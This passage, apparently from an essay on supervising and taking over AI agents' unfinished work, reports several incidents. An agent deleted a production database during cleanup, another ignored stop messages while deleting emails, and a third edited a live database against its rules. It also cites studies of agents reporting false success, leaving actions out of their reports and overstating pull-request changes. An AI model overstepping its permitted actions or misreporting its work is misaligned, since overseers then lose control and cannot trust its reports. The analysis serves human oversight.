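Some jobs need an irreversible step early on, such as buying a data set before analysing it, so the agent has to ask about that step early too, preferably before the user leaves. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) opens with a lost deposit that no compensating action can recover, and concludes that in such cases the system should let the user decide instead of rolling back. It also warns that when most steps become very easy to undo, people and agents start to treat the irreversible ones differently. Someone used to undoing everything might approve a payment as casually as an edit.

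### The address records at 18:40

At 18:40 the agent has converted 30,000 records. Of those left, 10,000 match its instructions and 20,000 have the whole address on a single line. What happens overnight depends on how the developer set up the job.

| Time | The agent replaced the old field | The agent kept both layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 18:40 | 30,000 customers have an address only in the new fields | All 60,000 customers still have their old address |
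| 22:00, a customer moves house | The website writes to the old field, so the record has two different addresses | The website saves the new address in both layouts |
| 07:00, the shop prints labels | Labels for converted customers come out blank | All labels print from the old field |
| 08:30 | The developer has to repair the records before answering the question | The developer answers the question |

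If the agent replaced the old field, restoring the backup from 18:00 would repair the addresses but erase every order placed since then. The agent could instead join the new fields back together, but that wouldn't recover anything the conversion had lost, such as a flat number that didn't fit any field.

If the agent kept both layouts, it can stop safely with little work. It finishes the current batch, saves a checkpoint, lets its lock lapse and makes sure none of its jobs are still running. It can then post its question and convert the other 10,000 ordinary records, stopping safely after any batch. An evening message to the developer might still save time, but the parcels no longer depend on it.

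### Agents stopped in mid-task

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev stopped an agent partway through a job, and the cleanup afterwards destroyed a live database. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. The agent, Claude Code, was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists what exists in a "state file", which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them.

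Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked the file and then ran a command that deletes everything listed in it. This deleted a course platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the database's automatic backups. Amazon found a hidden copy and restored the data 24 hours later.

When Grigorev cancelled the first command, the platform was still running and nobody else had lost anything. But there was no reliable record of which resources the agent had just created, so the stop failed the third condition of the test. Grigorev takes the blame for letting the agent run commands that needed a person's review. The new safeguards include a shared state file, protection against deletion, and a nightly test that restores the latest backup.

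Three days earlier, the AI researcher Summer Yue had tried and failed to stop an agent by phone. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue describes telling OpenClaw, an agent that takes instructions through chat apps, to suggest which emails to delete and wait for permission. The inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait got lost. The agent began deleting emails. Yue sent it several messages over three minutes, including "Stop don't do anything", but it continued until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it.

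A pause can also be safe by accident. In *Claude Code kept getting stuck while I was AFK*, Mauro had arranged to answer Claude Code's questions from a phone and then went to the gym. The agent stopped to ask permission for a "git reset", a command that can discard unsaved work, but the prompt appeared only on the laptop, so the job waited until the end of the workout. Mauro, who promotes a product that solves this problem, treats the wait as a defect. Yet Mauro had never asked for the reset, so it was the command that most needed a person's attention.

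Agents that get blocked often keep trying. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents thousands of tasks with a fault they couldn't get past. In 98.6% of runs they gathered enough evidence to recognise the obstacle, on average within eight steps. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34% carried on to the 80-step limit. Giving the agents a tool for calling a person reduced this considerably, but created a risk that they would hand over faults they could have fixed. In an unattended job, each extra call could take the work out of a safe state.

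### Work that cannot wait

Some work has no safe stop. If the shop's checkout fails at 18:40, the shop loses orders every minute, whatever the agent does.

If the deadline is predictable, the user can decide in advance. When a fare expires at midnight, for example, the user can decide at 18:00 to buy it if it costs less than €300. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent attach a default to its question, which applies if nobody answers within a set time. The default needs to be chosen carefully. In one example, a customer with two orders asks to cancel only one, and a support agent asks a colleague which one to cancel.

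Engineers on call for outages are the closest thing in software to fallback-ready users, because they have agreed to be reachable. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, they typically have to respond within 5 minutes for services that customers use directly and within 30 minutes for less urgent ones. That is far longer than the ten seconds a driver gets under the UN regulation, but an engineer may first have to find a computer.

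Agents are also starting to handle outages. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses software founder Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases but fears complex outages in which the agents' repairs make things worse before they call anyone. The person they call would then have to deal with both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making more.

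That is a prediction, but urgency can already lead an agent to break its rules. In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes telling Claude that a concert was under way and that an app for following shows wasn't working. Claude connected to the live database and edited one record directly, although it knew that all database changes had to go through prepared scripts. The app was a small personal project.

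The call should therefore go out early, for instance when the agent starts its first risky repair or after two attempts have failed. The person who answers needs a way to halt the agent that works from a phone and doesn't depend on the agent reading a message, which Yue didn't have. They also need permission to act, which the company should grant before the outage. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scenario in which the person best placed to stop a system has none of the required permissions and no equivalent of an escalator's red stop button.

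Next, the person needs a log of what the agent has tried, kept as it worked, and instructions for responding. Google's *Incident Management Guide* recommends up-to-date playbooks for finding and limiting faults, and regular practice in using them. Google's *Incident Response* adds a clear line of command. When an agent is involved, that should include a rule that once a person has taken charge, the agent makes no further changes unless that person asks for them.

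Finally, there has to be a quick way to reach a stable state, such as an earlier working version of the software, a recently tested backup, or a switch that turns off the broken feature. As paddo notes, a switch helps only if engineers built it in beforehand, because adding one during an outage requires the kind of release they are trying to avoid. With such a switch, the shop could keep showing its products while taking no orders. The company could let the agent use the switch itself if the person on call hasn't responded within five minutes.

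## What must a returning person work out before acting?

Suppose the developer set up the address conversion so that the shop kept both layouts, and the agent reached a safe stop. At 08:30 the shop is running normally and the morning's labels have printed. The developer finds 40,000 converted records, 20,000 single-line addresses that the agent has not changed, and one pending question.

A driver who takes over a Level 3 car may need 40 seconds to steer steadily again, but can see most of what matters through the windscreen and doesn't have to find out what the car did a kilometre earlier.

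The developer's screen shows only results, and a converted record looks the same whether the agent checked the rule used to convert it or guessed. During the night the agent may have tried splitting some single-line addresses at the last comma and given up when house numbers landed in the town field. It may have assumed that every postcode has five digits, or tested its script on 500 records that all came from one country.

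Context reconstruction means working out what the agent did, why, what it tested and what remains. Experts have to do it too. An experienced database engineer would read the conversion script faster than a novice, but the script wouldn't show which other rules the agent had tried or what the developer had meant by "convert". Skill helps people judge such facts, but unless the agent has left good notes, the engineer and the novice both have to look for them in a session log that may contain hundreds of commands.

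### From three minutes to an hour

How much the developer must find out depends on what the agent needs. It might need an answer about the single-line addresses, approval to switch the label printer to the new fields, or the developer to take over and convert the last 20,000 records. The times below are invented for illustration and assume that the agent left a script and a log but no summary.

| What the developer does | Answer | Approval | Takeover |
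|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the request and looks at a few addresses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Finds out which programs use the addresses | – | 5 | 5 |
| Reads the conversion script | – | 8 | 15 |
| Compares a sample of converted records with the originals | – | 10 | 10 |
| Searches the log for failed attempts and assumptions | – | – | 15 |
| Works out which records are finished and whether the script can safely run again | – | – | 10 |
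| Replies, or plans the first change | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total minutes** | **3** | **26** | **60** |

The developer can answer quickly because the agent is missing a preference that the developer already has. A vague question, such as how to handle "the exceptions", would take longer because the developer would first have to find out what the exceptions were.

A developer who approves the agent's request becomes responsible for its earlier work. If the town field is wrong in one record out of fifty, switching the printer will send parcels to the wrong place, so the developer has to check the conversion before approving. In a takeover, the developer must also avoid repeating the agent's failed attempts and damaging the records it has finished.

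Many people approve actions without doing these checks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who read the line-by-line changes did look more closely before approving some actions, including destructive commands and changes to database settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that the changes give them something concrete to check.

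### Remembering one's own unfinished work

Psychologists have mostly studied a simpler case, in which people come back to something they were doing themselves. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that people remember their intentions in the same way as they remember other things. Many earlier models had assumed a special store that kept unfinished goals intact and in order. In Altmann and Trafton's model, each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. Activation rises when the person thinks about the goal and then fades:

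m = ln(n / √T)

Here *m* is the activation, *n* is how many times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is the goal's age. Each recall takes about a tenth of a second in the model. If *T* is counted in the same steps, someone who concentrates on a goal for two seconds and then turns to something else has an *n* of 20, and *m* falls to zero, the model's threshold for retrieving a memory, when the goal is 40 seconds old (*T* = 400). By then, newer goals are more active and interfere with recalling the old one.

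A person can recall a faded goal only with a cue, such as an object on the screen or a related thought. The person must have linked the cue to the goal before the break by having both in mind together. Altmann and Trafton therefore emphasize the few seconds between an alert and the interruption, for instance while a phone is ringing, when people can form this link.

The model was tested on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free a large disk, players must first move the smaller ones and then remember why they did so. A computer simulation with no special memory store for goals reproduced the pattern of people's times and errors.

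Later experiments measured how long people take to restart. Altmann and Trafton's *Task Interruption* found that people took 3.8 seconds to resume a complex task after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted actions. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that longer and more demanding interruptions lengthened this delay, for breaks of up to a minute. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) used a related puzzle and found that people resumed faster if they had a moment to prepare before the break, but more slowly if the visual cues changed during it.

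These delays are too short to matter to someone who has been away all night, and the formula should not be extended from seconds to 14 hours. The finding about changed cues is more useful. A developer who leaves a file open at a particular line may rely on it the next morning to recall what they were thinking, and an agent that rewrites the file overnight removes that cue.

### Finding the place in a half-written program

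Programmers take much longer to resume their work than people solving puzzles in a laboratory. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, 12 at one company and 73 volunteers who used the Eclipse programming tool. A new session began whenever a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes without activity. They measured the "edit lag", the time from the start of a session to the first change to the code.

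The programmers made a change within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. In the recordings from the company, they made their first change without looking at other parts of the program in only 91 of 1,213 sessions (7.5%). They usually visited between two and twelve places first, with an average of seven.

Programmers who went straight back to the method (a small, self-contained piece of code) they had last edited were faster than those who looked elsewhere first.

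| Time to first change | Continued in the method edited last | Looked elsewhere first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 35% | 16% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 22% | 25% |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 23% | 22% |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 12% | 18% |
| Longer | about 8% | about 19% |

The two groups overlap, because more than half of those who continued in the same method had also looked elsewhere before changing it.

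Edit lag probably overstates the time needed to remember. Some programmers were starting a new task, and others may have spent the half hour hunting for a fault, which is useful work. The recordings also covered only the programming tool, so what looked like a break may have been a web search for examples. But these people were returning to programs they knew, often after a short absence, which probably made remembering easier. Parnin and Rugaber also cite a study of software companies in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. The earlier formula for how often to check on an agent also assumes 15 minutes for each visit.

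DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to themselves when returning to interrupted work. The developer with the address records has no such notes about the night's work, because they weren't there to write any.

### Operators who come in early

People who run industrial plants face something closer to a takeover. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when engineers automate a process and leave a person to step in if it fails. Operators who control a plant by hand remember, rather than raw readings, their own predictions and decisions about the process, which they will need for the next step. This picture takes time to build, so some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the plant was doing.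 An operator who suddenly has to take over an automated plant has had no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

Bainbridge's operators were trained professionals, so their half hour had little to do with lack of skill. But automation can also erode skill, because operators who only watch get out of practice. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs better control than usual. Developers who let agents write most of their code might be at similar risk.

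Missing context matters less when the process can wait longer. Bainbridge recommends shutting a plant down automatically if that is simple and cheap. If operators can safely leave the process alone for several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

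Work that an agent has left at a safe stop is easier to take over than a moving car or a failing checkout. The developer can start reading at 08:30 and take an hour without making anything worse. A driver gets ten seconds, and the engineer called to fix the checkout has neither the time nor the context.

Bainbridge also argues that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, someone who disagrees with the result can't trace it back to the step where they would have chosen differently. An agent working overnight may take thousands of steps faster than a person can read them.

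### When someone else did the work

The puzzle solvers and programmers in these studies were mostly returning to their own goals, but the developer is only partly doing so. The developer decided at 18:00 that the shop should have separate address fields, and rereading their instructions may remind them why. They never knew about the abandoned rule for splitting at commas, so on Altmann and Trafton's account no cue can help them remember it. They have to learn about it from the evidence, as they would with a stranger's program.

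The returning person could ask the agent why it acted, but its explanation may be wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, one of whom estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounded confident anyway. If the software condensed the conversation overnight, as happened with the agent working on Summer Yue's inbox, the agent may also have lost some of its reasons.

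The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they felt distant from code that an agent had written. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another wanted to make a tiny change, such as a different font size, but first spent a long time understanding the code. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after asking an agent to fix something, because it might have changed other parts too. The interviews were in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the problems may differ with newer agents or in smaller companies.

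In the same interviews, when full reconstruction took too long, many people relied on the agent's plan to review its work, assuming the agent had followed it. With the address records, a returning person might read in the plan that the agent would skip any record the website had already updated, and not check whether the script did so. If it didn't, customers who moved house that evening could have their old address in the new fields. Developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both shortcuts save time but fail when the agent misunderstood the job from the start, since it would probably build the misunderstanding into its tests too.

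Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how mentally demanding they found ten activities involved in supervising agents. Those they most often rated very or extremely demanding all involved work they hadn't done themselves:

- reading and checking code that wasn't their own (59%)
- keeping up with what had changed when the work was spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%)
- not knowing whether the result was right or finished (57%)

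In the same survey, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents agreed with that and also rated at least five of the ten activities as very or extremely demanding, so an agent can save its user hours of typing and still leave them with harder work.

Some of the uncertainty is justified. In the survey, 41% said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, so a developer who reads "conversion complete" at 08:30 can't assume the database conversion is finished. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did, so many users may have little to help them reconstruct a night's work beyond what the product saves automatically.

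The survey relies on what developers say they do. Its respondents volunteered, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and apparent bots. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to agent users in general, although the order of the three activities fits the interviews.

### Where the understanding comes from

A user who watches an agent work picks up some of this context. Park and colleagues observed 19 developers moving through seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Sheridan's older model of supervising machines treated checking the result as part of monitoring, but the developers saw Review as separate work, in which they read the changes, ran tests and tried the new feature. One said that the plan couldn't capture everything they intended, so the agent guessed at the rest, and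 the guesses became visible only in Review.

Developers who found a problem either gave the agent new instructions (Teach) or corrected the work themselves (Manual Fix). They usually chose Manual Fix when a change was simple or when explaining it would take longer than making it. These developers tended to take over when the task needed little context, whereas a Level 3 car hands over when it reaches something it can't handle.

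Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with nearly 13,000 comments. Maintaining an understanding of the agent's work was one of three demands that came up across several stages, along with keeping the agent to the user's intent and enforcing quality. Some developers read the code while the agent wrote it to know how the program worked. Others continued to write the difficult parts by hand because this forced them to understand what the agent was building.

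Neither approach suits someone who is asleep while the agent works, but they can still do much of the thinking beforehand. Several developers in the threads spent more effort on the plan, and one found that this settled many problems before the agent wrote any code. If the developer with the address records had decided at 17:30 how to split every kind of address, they would have known the rules in the morning and needed only to check that the agent had followed them. But a plan can't cover what nobody anticipated, and the single-line addresses were a surprise.

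The threads are weaker evidence than the observations. Park and colleagues chose them partly because a model had found many relevant passages in them, so they over-represent people who like to discuss supervision.

### How many agents can one person serve?

A user with several agents has to do this reconstruction again at every visit. Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. They define neglect time as how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction effort, in its simplest form, as the time a person spends on it at each visit. Then:

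fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

If an agent runs unaided for 45 minutes and each visit takes 15, it needs 15 minutes of a person's time every hour. One person can therefore serve four agents, since (15 + 45) / 15 = 4.

Even with equally capable agents, the number one person can serve depends heavily on what each visit involves. With the illustrative times for the address records, and agents that work for 45 minutes between visits, one person could serve 16 agents if they needed only answers, fewer than three if they needed careful approvals, and fewer than two if every visit were a takeover.

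The estimate also leaves several things out, and nearly all of them lower the number.

The formula assumes that agents stop one after another, so that none has to wait. If running times and visits instead vary at random around averages of 45 and 15 minutes, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 16 minutes before a stopped agent gets any attention. On average, 2.4 of the four agents are then working at any moment, compared with three if none had to wait.

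Olsen and Goodrich expect each visit to take longer as the number of robots grows, because the person has to choose which one to help and recall its situation. If every extra agent added two minutes to each visit, the estimate would fall from 4 to about 3.3.

**Unnoticed failure.** Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, but performance can look good while the robot is heading for a dead end. Similarly, an agent that has misread the address format could convert records quickly but incorrectly for 45 minutes, and that time would count as successful unattended work.

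Someone serving four agents has no time left for anything else. The formula also assumes that the person is always there, so it can represent a night's absence only as a 14-hour wait for every agent that stops.

Olsen and Goodrich thought that acquiring context was probably the task in a visit that limited fan-out most, however capable the robots became. This was their judgement, not an experimental result, but developers who run several coding agents describe much the same difficulty.

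For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran coding agents side by side, most commonly three at once. One participant returned to an earlier window and couldn't remember, or even find, what they had asked the agent there to do. Participants also didn't notice that agents had stopped to ask a question until they happened to look.

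The researchers then tested a dashboard that showed which agents were working, finished or waiting, and kept summaries of each session. In short coding tasks, 16 developers completed work 63% faster with it and supervised one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The dashboard seems to have helped them see which agent needed help far more than it helped with the harder problem of working out what help the agent needed.

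Better agents may not remove the limit either, if longer runs leave more to understand. Suppose a user needs one minute of reading for every three minutes an agent works. Fan-out is then four whether the agent runs for 45 minutes or nine hours, because reading time grows in proportion to the run. At that rate, the developer would need more than four and a half hours to catch up on an agent that had worked from 18:40 until 08:30.

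That is too pessimistic for the address records, because the agent converted the last 10,000 ordinary ones with a script it had already written. The developer has to read that script only once, however many records it handled. The time needed to reconstruct the agent's work depends on how many separate decisions it made. A night spent designing a new checkout page could involve hundreds, and the developer might not realize that the agent had a choice in each case.

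## How far can a handover record shorten the return?

An agent can spare the developer some of this reading by leaving a handover record, which is anything that helps someone else continue the work, such as notes, logs, test results and open questions. Researchers have tested such records much more on other AI agents than on people.

### Passing unfinished code to another agent

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much effort a handover record saves. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with tests to check each repair. The AI model Qwen started each task, and the researchers interrupted it after its first change to the program, after its first test result and, where a test had failed, after its next change. This gave them 181 interruption points.

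At each point they froze the files and gave them to a successor, along with the original task. Some successors got nothing else, while others also got the complete log of Qwen's actions, a free-form summary, or structured notes under fixed headings. Three models served as successors, making 2,172 runs in all. The table gives the median number of events (each successor action or tool result counts as one) and the share of tasks solved.

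| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
| Files and full log | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |
| Files and summary | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
| Files and structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |

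Every kind of record saved effort for every successor, cutting events by 20% to 59% and the text the model had to process by 42% to 63%. The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. All three models solved more tasks with the full log, but with a summary or structured notes only Devstral improved by more than chance could explain.

Successors with only the files needed the most events when Qwen had been interrupted just after changing the program in response to a failed test. The median rose to 122 events with Qwen as the successor and 191 with Devstral, because the files don't show what had been tested, what had failed or why the latest change was made. Of the 31 tasks interrupted at this stage, Devstral solved 6 with the files alone and 12 with the full log, while Qwen solved 11 with the files and 15 with the log. Gemma solved 12 with the files alone, 14 with the log and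 only 10 with the summary. This suggests that a short record can do harm, although differences of two tasks are weak evidence.

A record also protected finished work. At 61 of the interruption points, the program already passed the official tests and the successor only had to leave it alone. Devstral broke 14 of these programs when it had only the files, and one when it had a summary. At the 110 points where work remained and nothing had broken, successors finished only 24% to 28% of the tasks even with the most helpful record.

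Short notes sometimes left out a detail the successor needed. In one task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while successors with the log or the summary succeeded. In another, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the fault, the relevant test and what Qwen was unsure about. Some successors also acted on a mistaken interpretation in the notes, despite instructions to verify important claims.

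All the successors were AI models, which limits what the experiment can show about a returning developer. The full log added about 80,000 characters, which would take a person roughly an hour to read. The summaries and structured notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, or about two minutes. A person might therefore do better with the notes, although the models mostly did better with the log. KC and Budathoki also counted events instead of minutes and did not include the work of writing the notes. Their successors were fairly small open models, and a stronger agent might waste less effort without a record.

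### Finding the evidence and continuing the task

A successor may understand what happened and still do the wrong thing next. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six models separately on understanding earlier work and on continuing it. In 300 tasks, a model took over a software repair after another agent's first ten actions and had to identify the lines of code that mattered. In 739 invented tasks, it had to continue properly, for example by keeping to a plan the user had confirmed or by not repeating a completed step.

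The table shows the models' results when they received a structured record of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work. The first score, from 0 to 1, combines how many of the right lines a model found with how few wrong ones it included. The second is the average share of requirements met in the invented tasks.

| Model | Finding the relevant code | Requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
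|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.263 | 91.1% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.261 | 85.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.250 | 89.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.229 | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.192 | 79.5% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.189 | 89.5% | 47.2% |

Gemini ranked second at finding code and fifth at continuing the task, while GPT-5.4 ranked fourth at finding code and first at continuing the task. Claude did well at both, so being good at one doesn't rule out being good at the other. The rankings may differ partly because one set of tasks came from real software and the other was synthetic.

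Li and colleagues compared the structured record with an equally long extract from the end of the first agent's log. The record helped all six models find code, mainly because it kept 93% of the relevant file locations the first agent had found, while the extract kept only 13%. It also helped five of the six continue, but Kimi did worse with it.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried a prose summary of the same length, which was less useful than either the structured record or the extract. This differs from KC and Budathoki's experiment, where summaries and structured notes did about equally well. Some summaries were cut off at the end to fit the length limit, but structured records still led by about three points without those cases.

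Even with the complete history, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in only 58% of tasks. This rose to 85% when the researchers gave it the state it was supposed to work out. A full log therefore isn't enough, because the reader still has to work out the current state from it.

The successor can also fail to act on a correct record. In one task, the first agent had already changed the delivery address on an order, and only the final report remained. The record included this change, but Qwen made it again and never submitted the report. Repeating an address change is harmless, unlike repeating a payment. Across 19 tasks of this kind, Li and colleagues found that models repeated the change in 2 of 114 attempts with the structured record and in none with the extract.

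The advantage of structured records also depends on how the researchers scored the tasks. When they added a check that the model had reported the order's status correctly, the estimated effect of structured records on meeting every task requirement became negative for five of the six models, although most of those differences could be due to chance.

### What happens when people read the record

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began *Atlas* by interviewing 12 researchers and research engineers who used agents almost daily, some for runs of more than 19 hours. Nine typically spent at least an hour making sense of a run afterwards. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had set up an experiment with a sample of 20 instead of 2,000.

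Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which displays an agent's run as a branching tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show what the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and the reasons it recorded. Users can view the papers, experiments and findings it produced in six ways, such as a table or a timeline, and trace each item back to the decision behind it.

Fourteen researchers tried Atlas on questions from their own work. Each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer, and the order varied between participants. The runs had lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each. Participants had 20 minutes for each review, after a 20-minute tutorial. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median reported workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8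 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

Both workspaces contained the full account of what the agent had ruled out, but participants often missed it in the chat. How a record is arranged therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it is complete. Three participants found it easier to keep track of where they were in the ordinary workspace, and two of them said this was because they were still learning Atlas.

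The study measured how well participants felt they understood a run, but didn't test whether they actually did. Everyone had the same time limit, so the results don't show whether Atlas shortens a review. The researchers evaluated their own tool, and participants could tell which workspace was new.

The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) are a reason to be careful with such ratings. People missed errors when they reviewed lists of an agent's steps, and they found long lists overwhelming. Summaries were shorter but could hide the errors. A new interface made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

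Six of the Atlas participants went on to use it for about a week, and one of them used it to correct a mistake. The chat summary had suggested that an experiment ran successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to get the intended data.

### A trial with doctors changing shifts

Hospitals provide stronger evidence about people taking over each other's work. Doctors in training hand over their patients at every change of shift, and miscommunication is a leading cause of serious medical errors. The I-PASS programme standardised what they say and write at handover. Its name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

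*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a trial covering 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals. Researchers compared error rates before and after each hospital introduced the programme, which also included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep it going.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
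| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that better care could not have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and the spoken handover took no longer. Harm that the programme couldn't have prevented barely changed, which makes it less likely that patients were healthier in the second period. But the trial had no comparison group, and errors didn't fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals. The programme also combined several measures, so it's unclear how much the written record contributed.

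Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues later found that improvements in orthopaedic surgery handovers lasted for 18 months, but they found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions (*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 2022). So more complete handovers don't always bring a measurable benefit to patients.

Two lessons from I-PASS apply to agents. A fixed list of headings can help skilled people avoid mistakes without taking more of their time, and the receiver should repeat the main points back. A developer could write two sentences about what they believe the agent did and have the agent check them against its log before the developer changes anything. The hospital trial didn't measure how long the incoming doctor needed before acting, so it is stronger evidence for safer returns than for shorter ones.

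### When the agent writes its own record

An agent usually writes the account of its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with the logs of the same sessions, taken from the SWE-chat collection. In 162 reports (37%), the agent made at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support. In 57, it made three or more such claims.

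Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then corrected or withdrawn. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but it had relied on a health check of an older version. Another wrote "Done" after 225 tests had passed, although it had sent the code to the wrong copy of the project.

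Sorting out such a claim typically took three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time, and some cases took over half an hour. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and typing, and they cover only errors that users noticed. Someone who returns in the morning and trusts the record may miss an error.

Agents also leave things out of their final reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and found that agents mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions. This figure overstates the problem, because they matched each claim to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so even an excellent report would score low. Developers also don't need a list of every file the agent opened.

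More worryingly, the further the agent departed from its plan, the more the order of events in its report resembled the original plan instead of the work it had done. A developer who checks the report against the plan could then find that they agree and miss the change. The measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contained few claims, but the pattern held after the researchers controlled for the length of the plan, log and report.

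Similar errors appear in pull requests, which are proposals to merge code changes into the main program. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined descriptions that didn't match the code. In 45% of them, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22% it left out significant changes.

Part of the remedy is to have ordinary software write as much of the record as it can, so that the model has fewer facts to get wrong. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software filled in the list of changed files and the latest test command and result, and the model wrote only the rest, such as its uncertainties and the recommended next step.

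For the parts of the record that the agent writes, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claimed result to the action that verified it and marking any result that no action verified. In one session, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. A link would have led the reader to those searches, and the lack of one would have been a warning.

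Links have limits too. The 225 passing tests were real, but they didn't show where the code had gone. The reader has to check that the evidence concerns the same version, records and conditions as the claim.

A second model can do some of this checking before the developer returns. Yang and colleagues built a detector using GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Comparing claims with a log also cannot reveal a question that the agent failed to raise.

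### What the record should contain

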